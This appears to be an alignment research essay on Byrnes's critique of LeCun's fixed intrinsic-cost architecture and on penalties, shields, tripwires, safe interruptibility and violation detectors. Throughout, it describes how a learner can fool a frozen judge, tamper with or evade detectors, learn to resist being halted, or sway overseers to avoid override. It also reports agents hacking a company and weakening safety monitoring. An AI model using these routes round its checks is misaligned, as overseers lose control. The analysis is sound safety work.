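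Byrnes thinks removing these drives would not be enough. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to keep control of its situation. He also doesn't think treating the machine well would make it cooperative. People feel hunger and pain and can still be good colleagues, but they usually have inborn motives for kindness too. He points out that sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and being kind to them does not make them kind in return.

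### A frozen judge and an optimistic critic

The intrinsic cost therefore needs terms for kindness. LeCun described these in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video from the robot and score each moment from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" A neural network learns to predict the scores, and the designers then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

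This network could give excellent scores to a room of people strapped to beds and given so much heroin that they thank the robot for each dose. The robot might also discover that films of happy people lower its discomfort, and then adjust the picture until a meaningless texture lowers it further. It would be finding inputs that fool part of itself. Freezing the network prevents the robot from rewriting it, but also prevents the network from learning to tell films from real people, so the robot could exploit this flaw for as long as it runs.

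Byrnes also worries about the critic, which has to estimate the future discomfort of situations unlike any it has encountered. A machine that searches for the plan with the lowest estimate will tend to choose one whose discomfort the critic underestimates. Suppose every available plan would actually cause 10 units of discomfort, and the critic's estimates vary randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimate among ten plans will be about 7, and among a thousand about 3.5. The more plans the machine compares, the more it underestimates the discomfort of the one it chooses, even though it has done nothing to manipulate the critic.

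Both worries depend on details that LeCun had not specified. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the machine's internal description of the scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network harder to fool. But people would then have to label internal descriptions they may not understand. The world model also keeps learning, so the same pattern of numbers could come to mean something else while the frozen module still responded to it as before.

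In Byrnes's account, brains partly solve this problem because their predictors keep learning, and so keep translating new thoughts into signals that the inborn circuits can use. But predictors that learn can also make mistakes. A temperature sensor with a fixed threshold avoids such mistakes because it needs no learned translation, but it can detect only simple dangers, and recognising human distress requires something more complex.

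### What a fixed rule leaves open

A delivery robot can either cut across a playground or go round it. Its frozen rule assigns a penalty of 100 to hitting a person. Going round carries a penalty of 6 for time and electricity. Cutting across carries a penalty of 2, plus 100 times the predicted chance of a collision. The actual chance is 10%.

| What changes | Cost of going round | Cost of cutting across | Robot's choice |
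|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Goes round |
| The camera misses most of the children | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Cuts across |
| The weight on collisions falls to 0.3 | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Cuts across |
| A low battery makes the longer route costlier | 14 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Cuts across |
| The world model wrongly expects the children to move aside | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Cuts across |

The rule is the same in every row. Making it unchangeable protects it from training and from reward tampering that targets the rule itself, but leaves its inputs, its weight against other drives, and the machine's predictions about it open to change.

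LeCun's design allows the weight of the intrinsic cost to change. He wrote that the cost "may be modulated by the configurator", a component that adjusts the other modules to suit the task. This is sensible, since a robot fighting a fire should tolerate more heat than one washing dishes. But if the configurator learns, then a learned system controls the strength of a fixed signal, which is close to the brain's descending modulation of pain.

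A strict limit would help with some of these failures. LeCun's slides mention both guardrail "costs", which reductions in other costs could outweigh, and actions "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a limit. If the designers ruled out every plan with a predicted collision chance above 5%, the low battery and the reduced weight would no longer matter. The robot would still cut across if the camera missed the children or the world model was wrong about them, because it would estimate the chance of a collision at only 3%.

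Another LessWrong commentator pointed out that a machine with physical access to the module might leave it intact but attach something to its output, or disconnect it. A machine that disliked seeing harm could also set events in motion that would probably cause harm, then avoid finding out. However, a cost based on predicted harm would count against such a plan when the machine made it, provided the world model predicted the harm accurately.

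### Repairing the design

A third LessWrong commenter thought LeCun's design could work with changes, and suggested adding an "altruism controller". The controller would record how much of each plan's cost came from concern for people and how much from the machine's own needs, such as power. It would learn what balance to expect in each situation. For instance, saving energy would normally dominate the fine control of an arm, while human welfare should dominate a plan for the whole day. When the machine's own needs influenced a plan unusually strongly, the controller would make the machine reconsider the plan at a higher level or change its settings.

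The commentator also argued that some conflict between selfish and social motives might be useful, since a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The controller deals directly with how much weight the drives get. In the playground, it might detect that the robot had chosen a plan that put children at risk because its battery was low. It would probably miss the camera failure, because a robot that sees an empty playground has good reason to save electricity. The commentator conceded that the controller could fail unexpectedly and that the robot might tamper with it.

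A second suggestion was to give the critic components that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes replied that he would not know what code to write for this, even if one person's opinion settled every disagreement about ethics.

The same commentator thought "immutable" should mean that the intrinsic cost changes slowly, between versions of the machine and under human control. The world model might also have to change slowly, so that the cost module and its human overseers could keep up. The commentator suggested that the higher levels of the world model should perhaps stay much the same for five years at a time.

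That would conflict with LeCun's other aims. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, complain that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" after deployment and propose machines that keep learning from the world. They would use an outer process modelled on evolution to set the machine's initial state and the controller that directs its learning. If designers also set the intrinsic cost this way, it would be fixed during each machine's lifetime but optimised across generations. Selection could then build in a flaw as easily as a virtue if its tests did not distinguish between them.

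LeCun's broader reply is that engineers will improve the guardrails as they build the machines. Taylor (2023) reported that he compared demands for a solution in advance to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In Seoul in October 2026, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He expects AI to improve gradually across many fields and doesn't expect a machine able to dominate people to appear suddenly.

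Byrnes agrees that the problem may be solvable, since human brains can produce kindness. But he thinks the order of the work is crucial, because researchers could publish a recipe for capable but selfish machines before anyone knows how to make kind ones. He also doubts that engineers could fix each failure as they found it, because nobody has a reliable way to make neural networks behave well on inputs chosen to exploit their weaknesses.

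Gradual improvement works best when failures are visible and people survive them. Unlike a turbojet, a planner that minimises a flawed cost may in effect search for the flaws in that cost. LeCun could answer that a weak planner will find small flaws first, which would give engineers time to learn from them. This depends on whether those small flaws resemble the ones a stronger planner would find.

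The incidents of 2026 do not settle the dispute. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun calling such incidents "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked and that their developers had kept them in leaky, badly designed test environments. His account supports his view that better engineering would have helped, but it also shows that capable developers can build fixed barriers badly. These agents did not use his architecture. The DINO-WM robot planner in his slides is closer to it, but it scores plans by their distance from a target state and includes no guardrail cost.

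## Which penalties and tripwires are hardest to discount?

Even when nobody can rewrite a rule, a learner may get around it by finding a violation that earns more reward than the penalty takes away, or one that the detector misses. How hard this is depends partly on how the system responds to a detected violation. It could subtract points from the reward, put avoiding violations ahead of any reward, block the action or shut down.

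| Constraint | What the learner would have to change | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to reward | The balance, by finding a violation worth more than the expected penalty | Low, unless the penalty is so large that the learner stops acting |
| Violation score that takes priority over reward | The score, by committing violations that nobody counts | The learner gives up large rewards to avoid slight risks |
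| Shield that blocks actions | What the shield rates as safe | Lost opportunities when the shield blocks more than it needs to |
| Tripwire that halts the system | Whether the detector fires, or whether people leave it on | All work stops, even after a false alarm |

A penalty is the easiest of these to discount because it can fail even when the detector works perfectly. A priority rule or a shield fails only if the detector, or the model behind it, is wrong. A tripwire allows the first violation but prevents later ones.

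### Ranking violations above reward

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents lost 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each safety violation during training. Larger penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety. After training, the agents with small penalties operated most efficiently, so breaking the safety rule evidently improved their performance.

An alternative is to keep two separate scores. Alcaraz gives the example of an automated taxi with a passenger waiting beside the road. Stopping there is illegal because a parking spot is nearby.

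| Option | Expected reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

With a penalty of 30 per violation, stopping on the road is still the best option, at 70 points. The taxi obeys the law only if the penalty exceeds 40. Under a priority rule, the taxi considers only the options with the fewest violations and chooses the one with the highest reward. It then drives at 50 km/h, even if stopping on the road is worth a million points.

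In a simulation, a taxi trained this way learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points available to a law-abiding taxi. But the method relies on an accurate violation score. It chooses between options with equal scores by reward alone, so it will choose an undetected violation over a legal action for only slightly more reward. Exemptions are another weakness. In one version of the simulation, the taxi waited until evening, when it was allowed to speed.

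Strict priority can also be too strict, because a difference of 0.001 in expected violations rules out an option however much reward it offers. The taxi learns its scores from experience, so a difference that small may only be an error. Alcaraz therefore tried a tolerance margin. With a margin of 0.3, the taxi can accept 0.2 expected violations in return for more reward. This allows some discounting again, and since the taxi applies the margin separately to each decision, ten such choices could add up to two expected violations. With a margin of one violation, the simulated taxi took a shortcut across the pavement.

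*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that strict priority is still hard to optimise and suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reserves it for a few such objectives. Its agent ranks deference to people, their access to its off switch, truthfulness and low impact above its task. The paper proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation, even if the agent learns the score for each objective slightly wrongly.

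That design uses large gaps between the weights and a cap on the task reward. If a task can earn at most 100 points and a violation loses 101, no success can make up for a violation that is sure to happen. But a 10% chance of that violation lowers the expected score by only 10.1 points, so the gap has to be much larger if the penalty is to outweigh the reward even when the risk is small.

### Blocking the action

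A shield checks each action before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the learner replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both block the forbidden action no matter how much reward it would bring.

Designers often calculate a shield in advance from a model of the environment. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program calculates the risk of every action in every situation and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. In a small grid world where agents could slip into lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

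A shield depends on the accuracy of its model. If the designers assumed a dry floor, the shield will underestimate the risk on a wet one, and a learner that gains from going fast may discover this by trial and error. The shield also doesn't protect against any harm the designers left out.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a shield can force safe but inferior behaviour, and that most shields intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss of performance is avoidable in principle. The theorem assumes a perfect safety filter, which changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which the system might be unable to avoid failure. It also requires that training start from a safe state, that the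 environment not change, and that the same filter stay on after training. Under these conditions, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best policy that never fails, though a policy that risks failure could still get more reward.

Perfect filters are hard to build, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop safely afterwards. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter. With either filter, the car finally performed at least as well as cars trained without one.

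### When the shield comes off

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a filter corrected dangerous moves. When the filter was removed, robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes.

The filter had hidden the consequences of bad decisions. If one robot proposes to drive straight at another, the filter makes it swerve. The robot then reaches its goal, and the algorithm credits the dangerous proposal. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the robots never practise getting out of them.

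A different algorithm, which learned from the moves the robots actually made, reduced collisions to 8%. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained the robots to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions. These robots had no collisions in 300 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. They reached 93% of their goals, while the robots that kept colliding reached 100%. With 16 robots together, 7% of episodes included a collision, compared with every episode for robots that had not practised the filter's corrections.

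Penalizing the learner for every blocked action did not work well in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Agents lost 100 points each time the shield blocked them, but without the shield they were less safe than agents that had never had one. The researchers suggest that the penalty came too early, for actions that could lead to an accident rather than those that immediately caused one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing out the shield by applying it less and less often, so that the agent begins to experience the results of its mistakes.

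A shield resembles a withdrawal reflex without pain, which would protect the cook's hand but teach her nothing about hot handles. This matters less if the shield stays on. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) train and operate with the same shield, and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. But designers can have practical reasons to remove a shield. With 20 robots, the shield that Gadipudi and colleagues used needs every robot's position and proposed move, and its calculations take a third of the time between decisions.

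### Halting a learner without teaching it to resist

A halt is a weak penalty near the end of a task, when the learner has little reward left to lose. Earlier in the task, a halt can teach the learner to avoid being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes then yields an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

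Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of going outside differently:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the *actual* next action

Suppose that stepping outside earns nothing and γ is 0.9. Q-learning uses the best next action, which is carrying a box, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. That is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes outside. Sarsa uses the actual next actions, half of which are shutdowns, so it values going outside at only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa that makes the robot learn from the action it would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

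"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that both Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa eventually behave as if no further interruption will come. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the robot can reach any state from any other, and that it keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions would prevent this exploration, so the robot has to ignore some of them at first. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it could ignore up to 10% of interruptions after 100 visits to a situation and 1% after 10,000, which would be a serious weakness in an emergency stop.

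Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be given the same property. GRPO and other common methods for training language models are policy-search methods. Developers also can't safely delete the interrupted episodes from the training data, because this can also distort what the agent learns. If an operator stops a robot whenever it is about to fall off a cliff, deleting those episodes leaves only the cliff walks that went well.

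A learner that ignores interruptions also learns nothing from them. This is fine when a robot is stopped because of rain, but not when it is stopped because it was about to hurt someone. Designers face a trade-off, because a learner that can learn to behave better from being halted can also learn to avoid being halted.

The learning rule may matter less for an agent that can reason about its own off switch. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, uses the idea of instrumental convergence to argue that an agent with a settled goal could make an override less likely without harming anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge. The agent has no reason to do this if it is unsure of its goal and treats an override as useful information. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in AI systems, and the argument establishes that the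 incentive exists but not how strong it is.

An agent may also weaken a safeguard for more ordinary reasons. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Whatever the cause, a tripwire is safer if the agent has no permission to change it.

The tripwire should also fire well before any harm, because training can erode a narrow margin. Elite divers, for example, can black out before they reach the breath-holding breakpoint. Designers must then choose what the agent does next, since stopping immediately is not always safe. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption can switch the agent to any chosen behaviour, such as stepping back from a cliff edge.

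### Detectors that fail separately

All four constraints depend on a detector. A second detector helps most when it misses different violations from the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of violations, 1% escape both when the misses are independent, and 10% escape both when the detectors miss the same ones.

Running the detector outside the learner prevents the learner from interfering with it directly, but the learner can still tamper with the detector's inputs. A separate sensor can even increase the incentive to falsify those inputs, as in the example of the agent with pictures of diamonds on its camera.

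Training a learner against a detector favours violations that the detector misses. Li and Shi warn that a learned judge of compliance only moves this problem into the judge. Developers can keep a second detector out of training and use it only to count violations. But if they adjust the training until this detector also stops finding violations, they may be selecting a model that evades both.

A detector can lose accuracy without any pressure to evade it. Some detectors monitor a model's activations for a pattern associated with a violation. Further training can change that pattern without changing the behaviour. In a simplified case, suppose the detector scores how closely the activations line up with a fixed direction, and the alarm sounds at 0.8 or above. A violation that lines up perfectly scores 1. If later training rotates the violation's pattern by 45 degrees, the score falls to about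 0.71 and the alarm no longer sounds. Harmless activity could also rotate towards the fixed direction and set off false alarms.

Developers can check for this drift by testing the detector on known violations after every round of training and refitting it if its scores have moved. A detector that monitors the model's actions avoids the problem, because a command that deletes a database does the same thing however the network represents it. But such a detector can fire only after the model has issued the command, and it may miss harm spread over many innocent-looking steps.

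### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate detector can be hard to use when violations are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a violation, and a detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions.

| In a million actions | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless actions | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. A tripwire connected to this detector would halt the system about once every 99 actions. If people review the alarms instead, they may learn to dismiss them without looking because so few are real. The alarms would then have little effect, even though the machine had done nothing to weaken them.

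Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last 1% of violations. If the detector wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 10,000, about half of its alarms would be real. Requiring two of the original detectors to fire before raising an alarm would achieve nearly the same result, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But a learner could then avoid the alarm by evading only one of them. If either detector could raise the alarm, the learner would have to evade both, but false alarms would nearly double. One compromise is to run a quick automatic check when one detector fires and halt the system only when both do.

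### Testing whether a learner discounts a penalty

Researchers can test for discounting by changing the size of the penalty, much as Metoyer changed the charge for pressing the button. If the penalty acts only during training, they need to train several copies of the model, each with a different penalty size. λ should stay fixed during the test, because an adjustable λ would change the penalty.

Suppose a violation earns 3 points and the detector is supposed to catch half of all violations. A penalty above 6 points should stop the learner from committing them. If violations stop only when the penalty reaches 60, the learner is acting as if the penalty were a tenth of its stated size.

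An independent count of violations, for instance by people who inspect a random sample of actions, can help explain the gap. If it shows that the detector catches only 5% of violations, evasion accounts for the whole gap, since 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. If the detector does catch half, something else is weakening the penalty, perhaps because it arrives late or because normalisation shrinks it.

Researchers can then remove the penalty, continue training, and restore the penalty. They should use a copy of the system that cannot cause real harm.

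| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both counts fall as the penalty rises | The penalty works, and the point at which violations stop shows its effective size |
| Neither count changes | The penalty is not reaching the learner, is still too small, or has no alternative behaviour to encourage |
| Only the detector's count falls | The learner has come to evade the detector |
| Violations rise without the penalty and fall when it returns | The penalty still controls the behaviour |
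| Violations stay low without the penalty | Good behaviour has become a habit, or the learner has not discovered that violations now pay |
| Violations rise and stay high after the penalty returns | The learner has found violations that are more profitable or harder to detect |

A shield needs a slightly different test, because it can keep violations at zero while the learner keeps proposing them. Researchers can count how often the shield intervenes, then switch it off in a simulation. If it rarely intervenes and violations remain rare without it, the learner has probably learned to be safe in the situations the simulation covers. Gadipudi's first robots would have failed this test.

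All these tests require many actions when violations are rare. If the usual rate is one in 10,000 actions, researchers would need more than 200,000 actions in each condition to have a good chance of noticing that it had doubled. They would need fewer if they created situations in which breaking the rule is especially rewarding, but a model that detects the test may behave better there than it would elsewhere.
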